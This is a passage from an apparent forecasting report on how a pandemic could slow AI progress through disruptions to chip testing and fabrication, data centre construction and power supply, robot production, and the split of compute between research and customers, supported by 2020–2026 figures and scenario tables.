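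Testing depends on few companies too. DigiTimes reported in August 2023 that King Yuan and ASE, a larger Taiwanese packaging company, were part of Nvidia's supply chain for AI chips. Larger chips take longer to test, as King Yuan noted in its 2021 report, so each new generation needs more test machines for the same number of units. King Yuan builds many of its own machines, and in 2021 it couldn't meet demand for them because materials arrived late. Demand for testing remains strong. MA-tek, a Taiwanese company that analyses chip samples, had record revenue for four months in a row up to June 2026, according to DigiTimes' *MA-tek hits record June revenue on rising AI chip testing demand* (2026).

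Suppose the King Yuan outbreak happened again in 2027, at a company that tests 60% of the world's accelerators. Losing a third of its output for a month would delay 20% of that month's accelerators, or about six days of world production, which is less than 2% of a year's production. It would take several such outbreaks, or a much longer one, to matter for an AI takeoff.

Some materials have even fewer suppliers. Nitto Boseki, a Japanese company, makes nearly all of one type of fine glass cloth used in the boards beneath advanced chips, and it already couldn't meet demand in early 2026. A forecaster who considers only well-known companies will miss suppliers like this one.

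Finally, closed borders would delay new machines more than repairs. Toolmakers such as ASML keep service teams in Taiwan and South Korea, but installing a new lithography machine usually takes extra specialists from abroad. In 2020, Samsung got around this by chartering planes to take several hundred engineers to Xi'an, and South Korea and China agreed on faster entry for business travellers. ASML sold 31 of its most advanced machines that year, up from 26 in 2019 but short of the 35 it had planned.

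Expansion also continued in the second year of the pandemic. SEMI (2021), the industry's trade association, reported that North American makers of chip equipment billed $3.67 billion in June 2021, 2.3% more than in May. DigiTimes reported that two Taiwanese makers of the boards used in chip packages increased their June revenue by over 30% from a year earlier, mainly because of new capacity. One had just started new production lines in China. These are reasons to expect COVID-like border rules to cause delays of weeks or a few months rather than a complete halt.

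Even a short delay to expansion is costly when output is growing so fast. Better chip designs account for some of the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power sold, so suppose that new factory equipment accounts for growth of 1.8 times a year. If installation stops for *d* months and then resumes at the old pace, output stays below its planned level by

*g* = 1 − 1.8^(−*d*/12).

A one-month delay reduces output by about 5%, and a four-month delay by about 18%. The shortfall lasts until the chipmakers catch up with their original plans. An estimate based only on absence rates would miss it, because it can happen even if no worker at an existing plant falls ill.

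### Lost and postponed deliveries

For the two milder scenarios, the share of a year's deliveries that arrives late or never is

1 − (1 − *ma*)(1 − *g*),

where *a* is the on-site work lost in the year and *m* is the output lost for each unit of labour lost, at the slowest stage. King Yuan's forecast suggests an upper value of about 1.6 for *m*. The fabs that kept running suggest a value near zero for mild absence. The table gives a low, middle and high value in each cell, and rounds the totals to the nearest five points.

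| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost at existing plants | 1%, 3%, 8% | 6%, 12%, 19% | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| Delay to new capacity, in months | 0, ½, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 8 |
| **First-year deliveries late or lost** | **0%, 5%, 15%** | **10%, 20%, 35%** | **30%, 45%, 65%** |
| Share of this that is only postponed | About three quarters | About half | About a quarter |

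In the COVID-like scenario, plants lose 5% of on-site work, and *m* is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.6. The middle value is well below 1 because plants can cover scattered absences with overtime. The record of 2020 and 2021 would support an even lower value, but packaging and memory have less slack now than they did then.

In the 1918-like scenario, 12% of on-site work is lost, and *m* is 0.5, 1 or 1.6. Overtime helps much less when a quarter of the staff are away for eight weeks, and the waves might reach Taiwan and South Korea at different times. Plants could reduce *m* by training people for several jobs and spreading workers across separate dormitories. Halving the absence rate in this scenario would also halve the output loss, reducing the middle total from 20% to about 15%.

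The essential-services scenario needs a different method, because power failures would stop machines even where workers turned up. The low estimate assumes that plants lose 60% of their output for three months, then a little more output while restarting. The middle estimate assumes that they lose 90% for three months and restart more slowly. The high estimate assumes that they stop completely for three months, then run at half speed for six. Taiwan or South Korea might give its chip plants priority for electricity, since chips are among the main exports of both, and this would make the low estimate more likely.

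The timing of a stop also affects these figures. When deliveries grow 2.5-fold in a year, about 17% of the year's new computing power arrives in the first quarter and about 34% in the last. The same three-month stop could therefore hold back twice as much computing power at the end of the year as at the beginning. The table uses an average.

A loss is more likely to be permanent if it happens in a fab than in testing. If testing stops, finished chips queue up, and testers can work overtime later to clear the backlog. If a fab stops, only spare capacity can replace the wafers it would have made. A fab that normally runs at a share *u* of its capacity, and can run at full capacity afterwards, needs *u*/(1 − *u*) months to make up one lost month. That is 4 months at 80% of capacity, 9 months at 90% and 19 months at 95%. The share of the loss that is only postponed shrinks as the scenarios get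 worse, because most of the loss in the COVID-like scenario would fall on testing and assembly, while most of the loss in the essential-services scenario would fall on fabs.

The postponed shares are judgements that assume chipmakers catch up within about a year. Using the middle values, the permanent loss would be about 1% of a year's deliveries in the COVID-like scenario, 10% in the 1918-like scenario and a third in the essential-services scenario. Growth would make even a permanent loss less important over time. At 2.5-fold annual growth, factories a year from now could produce in about twelve days the computing power they produce in a month today, provided that growth had resumed.

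## Estimating delays to data centres and robots

Electricians, construction workers and repair technicians have to work on site. Without them, data centres under construction would open late, and those already running could lose capacity. Late openings are much more likely, but a loss of running capacity would do more immediate harm, since researchers and AI agents depend on it. Robots matter less to AI progress today, but a takeoff that needed them would be vulnerable to a pandemic for years.

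### Building sites in 2020

British construction output fell by 40.2% in April 2020, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and in June it was still 24.8% below February's level. The shortfalls from March to June add up to a little more than one month of normal output.

Infrastructure projects lost much less, about eleven days of work in the second quarter, and by June infrastructure work was 3.7% below February's level. ONS suggests that larger sites stayed partly open because workers could keep their distance more easily. A data centre campus is also a large site, but much of the work happens indoors, as it does in an office block or a factory. In June, private commercial building was still down by 23.5% and private industrial building by 31.5%.

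New construction orders fell by 51.1% in the second quarter, to the lowest level since records began in 1964. A fall in orders does not reduce output at first, because crews are still finishing earlier projects. If a data centre takes two years to build, a pause in new projects in 2027 would reduce openings in 2029.

Many American sites also closed, including some that could legally have stayed open. In a trade association's survey of over 800 construction firms, more than two-thirds reported delayed or cancelled projects, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. Government orders accounted for less than 30% of the cancellations. Owners more often stopped work because they feared the virus.

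Technology companies made similar decisions. Facebook suspended the expansion of its data centre in Clonee, Ireland, and reduced work in Huntsville, Alabama, to protect workers' health, according to its statements in CRN's *Coronavirus Forces Facebook To Delay Data Center Construction Projects*. Google halted projects worth about $1.6 billion in Iowa and Ohio, as Industrial Info's *Google, Walmart, Total Among Latest Companies to Halt U.S. Projects Amid COVID-19* reported. But construction continued in Northern Virginia, where local officials treated it as essential. Amazon applied to fast-track a new campus there, according to Data Center Frontier's *Pandemic Poses Challenges for Data Center Construction, Supply Chain*.

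The pauses had only a modest effect on the number of openings. The largest cloud companies opened 52 data centres in 2020, down from 59 in 2019, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Many of the 52 must have been nearly finished when the pandemic began, so the count is weak evidence about delays to sites at an earlier stage.

Sites that stayed open also got less done per worker. New Horizons Foundation's *Pandemics and Productivity* (2020) estimates that American sheet-metal, heating and mechanical contractors lost 17.9% of their productivity, or about 85 minutes of an eight-hour day. Cleaning, protective equipment, access rules and paperwork took up 8.7% of working hours, based on records of more than 20,000 hours. A parallel study of electrical contractors found a similar share. The other 9.2% covers less direct effects, such as anxiety, absent colleagues and rearranged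 shifts, and is harder to verify. Contractors commissioned the study partly to support claims for compensation, so 17.9% is best treated as a high estimate.

### Shortages after sites reopened

Workers and equipment can stay scarce long after a site reopens. American construction lost more than a million jobs between February and April 2020, about 14% of the total, and employment did not return to February's level until March 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Weak demand for some kinds of building explains part of the delay, but electricians and other skilled workers who leave are also hard to replace because training takes years.

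The equipment shortage began more slowly. In spring 2020, analysts told Data Center Frontier that they saw no widespread shortage of power or cooling equipment. Two large developers, Digital Realty and CyrusOne, had access to enough equipment for 8 to 12 months of construction. Vertiv, which makes such equipment, expected factory closures in China to cost it $70 million to $90 million in first-quarter sales, less than a tenth of its normal quarterly sales.

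Much longer delays followed when demand recovered. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2024 that average transformer lead times had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120. Switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects a site's power supply, also became scarce. As with chips, pandemic disruption was only one cause of the shortage. Utilities were also replacing old equipment and connecting more wind and solar farms, and developers were building more data centres.

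### Delays that move the opening date

In a large project, most tasks have some slack, which means they can run late without holding up the rest. The chain of tasks with no slack is called the critical path, and any delay on it moves the opening date. In this example, a data centre needs a finished building, accelerators and a power supply, followed by one month of final tests:

| Part of the project | Ready in month | Slack |
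|---|---|---|
| Building and interior work | 19 | 7 months |
| Accelerators | 22 | 4 months |
| Transformer and grid connection | 26 | None |
| Opening, after final tests | 27 | |

A two-month delay to the building changes nothing, and the site still opens in month 27. The same delay to the transformer or the grid connection moves the opening to month 29. In general, if each part of the project is *d* months late and has *s* months of slack, the opening is delayed by

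the largest value of *d* − *s*, or zero if every value is negative.

Suppose a pandemic delays the building by nine months, the accelerators by three and the power supply by two. These delays add up to 14 months, but the site opens only two months late. The building now has no slack left, though, so any further delay to it would also delay the opening.

Real schedules have less slack than this example. Accelerators are expensive and lose value quickly, so owners try to have them delivered just as power becomes available. The same electricians may also work on both the building and the power supply, so an outbreak among them would delay both. The chance of a late opening rises quickly with the number of parts that have no slack. If four such parts each have an independent 30% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 76%. The chance is lower if a single outbreak causes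 all the delays, but still at least 30%.

A forecaster should therefore find out which part of each large site is due last. For many sites in late 2026, that part is the power supply.

### Lead times and power in late 2026

Larger projects have longer lead times. Epoch AI estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years to build a data centre, and two to three years to build a very large one or its power plant. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to lead times, although it says the effect could be smaller. It expected longer lead times to slow the growth of computing power. Chip sales have kept growing quickly so far, but the largest sites now under way will take years to finish.

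An outbreak can disrupt more projects when lead times are longer. If the lead time is three years rather than six months, an outbreak can disrupt everything that developers began in the previous three years, not just the orders of the previous six months. But a longer project also gives its builders more time to catch up. For example, a crew that loses two months of work while waiting for a transformer may still finish the building before the transformer arrives.

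The transformer factory has no such opportunity if it is already running at full capacity. If it closes for two months, every order in its queue moves back by two months. An outbreak in 2027 could therefore delay a site's opening in 2029, even if nobody at the site fell ill. The delay would shrink only if the factory expanded or other customers cancelled.

The International Energy Agency's findings suggest that this problem is widespread. A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists new transmission lines as a bottleneck for data centres, alongside the shortages of equipment and grid connections described earlier. In its annual outlook in November, the agency counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and found that electricity production and distribution were barely keeping up with the growth of AI data centres (Morales, 2026, *AI data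 center power demand will double by 2030*). A pandemic that stopped work on transmission lines could delay many of these sites at once.

Some developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations on site. The IEA calculates that these stations need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to keep the supply reliable when a turbine fails. This adds to the demand for turbines, orders for which had already risen by 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6. On-site power also requires more equipment and more construction workers, and a pandemic would make both scarcer.

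AI data centres also need equipment that older ones did not. Their power use can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA, so many will need large batteries to smooth the load. The batteries and the electronics that control them depend on materials from a few countries, notably China. A site with a grid connection and a full set of accelerators could still open late for lack of these parts.

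Data centre staff are scarce even without a pandemic. In a 2025 survey of data centre companies by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, hiring ranked among the top three challenges, along with manufacturers' lead times and costs. Almost a quarter of respondents named keeping staff as their greatest challenge (Weinschenk, 2025, *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*). Data centres would therefore enter a pandemic with few spare workers.

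### Keeping data centres running

A data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build. Uptime Institute says two or three people per shift, day and night, is one of the larger crews it sees. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so a site with a crew that size would employ 10 to 15. These staff look after power and cooling, while others repair the servers. The largest AI campuses need many more people. Meta expects to employ about 500 at its Hyperion site in Louisiana.

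In March 2020, operators tried to protect these crews by keeping everyone else out. Equinix, one of the largest data centre companies, barred most visitors, customers and contractors from its sites in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. *COVID-19* (Abdel, 2020), a statement from its head of operations, said that all its sites remained fully operational and that Equinix technicians could do repairs for customers who had to stay away. The Uptime Institute's *COVID-19* (2020), a bulletin for operators, advised postponing projects that might affect a running site. Many builders also kept construction crews away from running sites, and some worked only on new ones.

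Uptime also recommended splitting staff into two teams that never met, each working for two weeks and then isolating for two. Vertiv's *Minimizing Facility Risk During Critical Times* repeats the advice. This would protect half the staff from an outbreak in the other half, but it requires extra staff. If a site has 12 qualified staff and needs two at all times, each of the six people on the working team has to work 56 hours a week. Uptime considered housing staff on site a last resort because it might spread the virus faster, as happened in King Yuan's dormitories a year later.

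These precautions seem to have been enough. In May 2020, the market research firm 451 Research (2020) reviewed the results of seven large American data centre companies. None had reported any disruption to running sites, across about 8,500 megawatts of capacity. This is good evidence that data centres would keep running in a COVID-like pandemic, but weak evidence about a pandemic in which power fails or most technicians stay away.

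No operator has published a test of how long an AI data centre can run without repairs, but failure rates allow a rough estimate. In 2024, Meta reported about 220 failures of GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. If each failure had disabled a server with eight GPUs and nobody had repaired it, the cluster would have lost about 0.2% of its servers a day, or 16% in three months. The actual loss from these faults would be smaller, because restarting a server often fixes the problem. However, if a cooling pump and its backup both failed, a whole hall could shut down within minutes.

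Data centres would run out of fuel much sooner than they ran out of working servers. Many store enough diesel for one to three days. A one-gigawatt site would burn roughly six million litres a day, or nearly 200 tanker loads, if its generators could carry the full load. An operator could not keep up those deliveries during a breakdown of freight, so a large AI site without grid power would have to shut down most of its chips. On-site gas turbines would do better as long as the pipelines kept working.

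Spare parts would probably last for weeks or months, depending on the part. In 2020, Uptime warned operators to expect long shortages of critical spares and consumables. Filters, pumps and cables can be cheap to stockpile, but few owners will keep a spare high-voltage transformer.

### Estimates for each scenario

For the two milder scenarios, let *a* be the on-site work lost to absence in a year and *p* the output lost to precautions such as distancing and cleaning. The construction work lost, in months, is

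12 × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)].

The absence *a* is 5% in the COVID-like scenario and 12% in the 1918-like scenario. The low, middle and high values of *p* are 5%, 10% and 18%. The high value counts some absence twice, because the contractors' study included the effects of missing colleagues. The table rounds lost work to the nearest half-month. It covers sites already under construction when the pandemic begins and assumes their accelerators arrive on time.

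| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction work lost, in months | 1, 1½, 2½ | 2, 2½, 3½ | 3, 3, 3 |
| Closures, late equipment and restarting, in months | 0, ½, 2 | 1, 1½, 4 | 2, 3, 7 |
| Slack, in months | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| **Delay to opening, in months** | **0, 1, 4½** | **1, 3, 7½** | **3, 5, 10** |
| **Computing lost at running sites in the first year** | **0%, 0%, 1%** | **0%, 1%, 3%** | **5%, 15%, 25%** |

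**COVID-like.** The estimated half-month delay from closures and late equipment is close to the eleven days that British infrastructure projects lost in spring 2020. Facebook's and Google's construction pauses support a higher estimate, but they affected only some sites.

**1918-like.** Late equipment matters more here because the waves would also hit transformer and switchgear factories, which already have full order books. The high value for computing lost at running sites is 3%, based on the assumption that unrepaired faults idle 6% of the chips during the 24 weeks of the waves.

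In the **essential-services** scenario, construction stops for three months, then restarts slowly because utilities repair the existing grid before they connect new customers. Sites already running lose 20%, 60% or all of their computing during those three months. An owner with on-site gas and a well-protected crew could keep the loss near 20%, while a site that depends on a failing grid could stay down for longer than three months and lose more than a quarter of the year's computing.

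### Robots during COVID-19

COVID-19 disrupted robotics research more than other AI research in 2020, because people need to be near robots to repair and reset them. Universities closed most of their laboratories that spring and reopened them gradually with fewer people inside. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cancelled the physical part of a cave-exploration contest for robots but held the simulated part.

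Remote access helped with some robotics work. In 2020, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany began a contest in which teams around the world sent programs to its three-fingered robots over the internet. The robots handled small objects inside an enclosed frame, so they could run for long periods without a person nearby. Running unattended would be much harder for a robot that walks around a building and sometimes falls over. Developers also train robots on recordings of people controlling them, and a lockdown would interrupt the recording if the operators work in the same room as the robots.

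Factories installed about as many robots in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, as in 2019. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counted about 380,000 new industrial robots in 2019, 384,000 in 2020, 517,000 in 2021 and 553,000 in 2022. In 2020, installations rose by about 20% in China, where factories reopened early, and fell by about 10% in the rest of the world.

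Labour shortages and fear of infection during a pandemic make robots more attractive to employers. *The Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Construction Labor Force*, an engineering paper, makes this case for construction, and Uptime Institute reported that some data centre operators had begun large automation programmes to reduce their need for on-site staff. But travel limits keep out the engineers who install robots, and factory closures delay the parts. The installation figures suggest that these obstacles outweighed the extra demand outside China in 2020, and that the extra demand may have been stronger in 2021. Some of the 2021 increase must have come from postponed orders and the boom in electronics.

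### What robots could replace in late 2026

Robots can't yet replace most of the people who build and repair data centres. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. On construction sites, specialised machines can mark out floors or install solar panels, but people still do most of the wiring and plumbing. Repair technicians have to find unexpected faults in cramped spaces, which is harder for a robot than repeating a known task.

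There are also too few general-purpose robots to fill in for many absent workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, and about 570,000 robotic arms. But a factory arm bolted to the floor can't do an absent electrician's job.

Remote control may be more useful in the near term. Binder notes that people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that this was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. A pandemic could create the same need in a data centre. A technician at home might use a simple robot to swap a server tray, if the owner had installed and tested the robot beforehand.

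A pandemic would also slow the growth of robot production. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest constraint on humanoids is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into a strong, slow movement. World output of reducers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the number made in 2025. Weak demand therefore limits production today, but the supply of reducers would matter if robots became much more useful. Many suppliers and robot makers are in the same industrial areas in China, so one regional lockdown could stop both.

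As with chip factories, a pause in expansion causes a larger shortfall when production is growing faster. If production doubles every nine months, a three-month pause leaves output 21% below its planned level. For robotic arms, whose production doubles about every eight years, the shortfall is only 2%.

### A takeoff that depends on robots and factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes three stages in which AI could speed up physical production. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and make them far more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers, robot factories build more robot factories, and the whole system doubles about once a year. The third would use nanotechnology, with machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

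Binder reaches a similar doubling time by a different method, using American data on what each industry buys from the others. If machines did all the work, an economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The estimate assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which does not exist yet.

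The start would be much slower, because the robots and automated factories would not exist yet. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double at first, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Companies would also compete for construction workers and machinery, and more people might work in factories than before. Physical production would then depend heavily on human workers while AI research was becoming fully automated.

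A pandemic during those years could do much more damage than one during a short software-driven takeoff. A 1918-like wave would keep 25% of on-site workers away for eight weeks, while nearly every other part of the expansion depended on something they build. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for ten million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run. New robot factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so a delay to one round of factories would also delay the next.

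A pandemic is also more likely to begin during an industrial build-out because the build-out takes longer. If, for illustration, the chance of a severe pandemic were 2% a year, the probability of one beginning would be 2% during a one-year software-driven takeoff and 11% during a six-year industrial build-out.

The exposure should shrink as robots take over more of the work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. They could also fill in for absent workers during a pandemic, but only if they had already trained for those tasks. Otherwise, the absence of a few specialists could still idle many robots.

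## Estimating the change in computing demand and investment

A pandemic can slow AI research even if every chip keeps running, because customers, hospitals and governments may all want more computing power at once. It also changes how much money companies have for new chips. Extra demand might leave researchers with fewer chips in the first months, then bring in revenue that funds a larger supply a year later, so an estimate needs to treat the two effects separately.

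### The surge of 2020

Internet traffic rose by 15% to 20% within about a week when European governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020. Feldmann, Gasser and colleagues measured the increase in *The Lockdown Effect* (2020), using data from a large internet provider in central Europe and three exchanges where networks connect. Traffic from some tools for remote work, such as video conferencing, more than tripled. The networks handled the extra traffic, mainly because most of it came outside the usual evening peak. Streaming companies also lowered the resolution of their videos. *Social Distancing and the Internet* (2020) cites a larger increase of 40% between February and April, but this figure, from the network company Sandvine, covers a longer period and different networks.

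Video meetings grew much faster than total traffic. Zoom went from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, counting a person once for each meeting they joined. Microsoft Teams users spent over 900 million minutes a day in meetings and calls during one week in March. By late April the daily record was 2.7 billion minutes, according to Microsoft's *Update #3* (2020).

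Teams runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so the surge left less capacity for other customers. Microsoft limited free offers and capped what new subscribers could use, but existing customers kept their quotas. It gave priority to emergency services, medical supply systems and health applications, and to keeping remote workers connected. In seven regions, including much of western Europe, requests for some types of server failed more often than usual, though Microsoft reported no significant disruption to its services. Under these rules, an AI developer with a signed contract would probably have kept its chips, while a new customer might have had to wait.

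During the lockdowns, the number of people using Microsoft Teams for calls and meetings in Italy rose 775% in one month. The figure is often quoted as the rise in demand for Microsoft's cloud as a whole. Microsoft first published it that way but withdrew the claim two days later, as CRN's *Microsoft Corrects Misstatement Of 775 Percent Surge In Demand For Cloud Services* explains. The figure is a good example of how fast use of a single product can grow in a lockdown, but it is far too high to use as an estimate of growth in total demand for computing.

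### Computing power for fighting the disease

In late March 2020, the White House, the US Department of Energy and IBM launched the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave scientists free time on supercomputers and cloud services. By July it supported more than 65 active projects with at least 485 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). The consortium's website lists totals of 114 projects, 603 petaflops and 49,800 GPUs.

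Folding@home, which uses volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins, grew even larger, from about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic to more than a million within months. Its combined speed passed 1,000 petaflops that spring. Most of these devices were ordinary computers that would otherwise have been idle, so the project took almost no computing power from AI research.

Owners volunteered computing power in 2020, so governments did not have to seize it. The amounts were small by today's standards. If all of the consortium's GPUs were Nvidia V100s, a leading chip of the time, they could do about as much AI work as 6,000 of Nvidia's later H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly 300 times as much.

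A government could now want much more computing power, to run AI agents that help develop treatments or analyse hospital records. Five per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 14 times the consortium's GPUs. If research used half of OpenAI's compute and OpenAI took the full 5% from it, research would lose 10% of its compute.

The Defense Production Act lets the American government require companies to put its contracts ahead of others. President Trump used the law in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. An AI company would presumably get paid for such a contract, but it would lose the use of the chips needed to fulfill it. Officials might also want the company's best unreleased model and the staff who know how to run it.

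Such an effort could start slowly if nobody prepares for it. *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a US National Science Foundation presentation on lessons from the consortium, recommends a standing organisation to review proposals. The consortium supported only open, publishable work, and the presentation concludes that substantial help from private companies requires agreeing on intellectual property rules beforehand. Voluntary help seems most likely in a COVID-like pandemic, and compulsory orders are more plausible in a worse one.

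### Research or customers

Ordinary customers would probably take more chips away from an AI company's research than governments would. A developer with 100 units of compute might use 60 for research and 40 for customers. If customer demand rises by half, to 60 units, and the developer serves all of it without getting more chips, research falls to 40 units, a cut of one third.

The developer has several ways to reduce the cut:

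| Response | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Research compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all the extra demand | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| Ration, and serve half of the extra demand | 50 | 50 | 17% |
| Raise prices by 25% | 48 | 52 | 13% |
| Move a third of requests to a smaller model | 45 | 55 | 8% |
| Rent 20 more units | 60 | 60 | None |

In the price example, total customer spending is held constant, so a 25% price increase cuts customers' use from 60 units to 48. The developer earns as much as it would by serving everyone at the old price, and keeps 12 more units for research. The smaller model needs a quarter of the compute per request. A developer could combine these responses and might end up with more research compute than before the surge.

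In general, the share of research compute lost is

*gfc*/(1 − *c*),

where *g* is the rise in customer demand, *c* is the share of compute that customers used beforehand, and *f* is the share of the extra demand that the developer serves with research chips. The loss grows quickly with *c*. At a company that splits its compute evenly, the same 50% rise in demand would cut research by half.

Published figures support both splits. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites press reports suggesting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, a split of about 60% to 40%. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If customers' share has kept growing, a surge in demand in 2027 would harm research more than one in 2024 would have.

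A developer can't always move chips between research and serving customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may not control that capacity. If they don't, the cloud company would have to find the chips to serve extra customers. That would protect the developer's research for a while, unless the cloud company found those chips by offering the developer less capacity.

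The effect of new demand also depends on the time of day. In 2020, most of the new internet traffic came outside peak hours, when providers had spare capacity. The same pattern in AI use would be a problem for companies that train their models in those hours, because the new demand would compete with training for computing capacity. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

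The length of the surge matters as much as its size. Cutting research compute by a third for three months removes about 8% of a year's research compute if total compute stays constant. A permanent fall in research's share is more serious, though growth in total compute limits the damage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a developer whose research share fell permanently from 60% to 40% would regain its old level of research compute in three and a half months, but would stay three and a half months behind its original path. If a pandemic also stopped new chips from arriving, research compute would not recover until deliveries resumed.

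A surge would also make it harder to replace absent researchers with computing power. In the earlier example of easy substitution, a company made up for a 30% loss of research labour by increasing its research compute by 34%. For the developer above, the same increase would mean taking about 20 units from customers when they want 20 more.

### The shortage of 2026

AI companies had to ration compute in early 2026 without a pandemic. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora partly to free capacity and set daily limits for some paying users, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic restricted use during weekday peak hours, and Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 in November 2025. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several leading labs worried they had bought too little compute.

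A developer that rations customers' use to protect its research may lose customers to one that does not. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits. In a pandemic, all developers might run short of computing at the same time, which would make it easier for each of them to ration.

By the third quarter, Anthropic was paying for extra capacity instead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in three months. This 47% increase, despite price cuts, is close to the 50% surge in the example, so AI companies already cope with growth of that size in an ordinary quarter. But Anthropic relied on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals and contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

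In a pandemic, short-term capacity might not be available at any price. Labs could in principle draw on a large pool, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But the rest serves other businesses, many of which would also be busier in a lockdown. Anthropic warns in its investor prospectus that its cloud suppliers compete with it and could put their own needs first (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

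The shortage had begun to ease by late November. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described startups that had apparently rented too many servers.

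This spare capacity would cushion the first weeks of a pandemic that began now, but it is probably small, because rents for one common Blackwell chip were still well above their August level after the recent fall. When the pandemic begins, rental prices would give forecasters an earlier indication of free capacity than company reports.

### Boom and reversal, 2020 to 2023

Cloud revenue growth slowed at Amazon and Microsoft in the first half of 2020. Amazon's cloud revenue was 33% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter and 29% higher in the second. Growth at Microsoft's Azure fell from 59% to 47%. Video calls and online shopping needed more servers, but airlines, hotels and other struggling customers cut their spending. Growth later picked up, reaching 40% for Amazon's cloud business at the end of 2021.

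Technology companies' capital spending rose unevenly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $22 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020, slightly less than in 2019. Amazon's capital spending more than doubled to about $40 billion, but much of that went into warehouses and delivery. Meta's rose later, from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022. Companies therefore had to meet most of the extra computing demand of early 2020 with servers they already owned or had ordered.

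Governments and central banks made the boom possible. In March 2020, investors demanded about four percentage points more interest to lend to large American companies than to the US government, up from about one point in February. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero and announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and the gap soon narrowed. Congress passed about $5 trillion of support over two years. Households that could not travel or eat out spent much of their money on goods and online services.

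Technology companies hired as if the demand would last. Meta had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022. By then people had returned to shops and offices, American inflation had passed 9%, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, which went from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by mid-2023. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts the following March. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs. Amazon's cloud growth fell to about 12%, and venture capital investment dropped by roughly a third in 2022.

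AI largely escaped the reversal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as Meta's first layoffs. In January 2023, Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. The slump may have helped AI companies recruit. But AI investments were still small enough for a profitable company to fund from its own cash.

The Federal Reserve and the American government may not be able to support the economy as they did in 2020. The Federal Reserve was able to cut interest rates then because inflation was below 2% when the pandemic began. If a more severe pandemic closed factories and killed many workers, shortages could raise prices, and a central bank would have to choose between controlling inflation and helping borrowers. The American government also has less room to borrow, since its debt has grown from about 80% of national income in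 2019 to about 100%. It could still spend heavily in an emergency, but lenders might demand higher rates.

### Spending commitments in 2026

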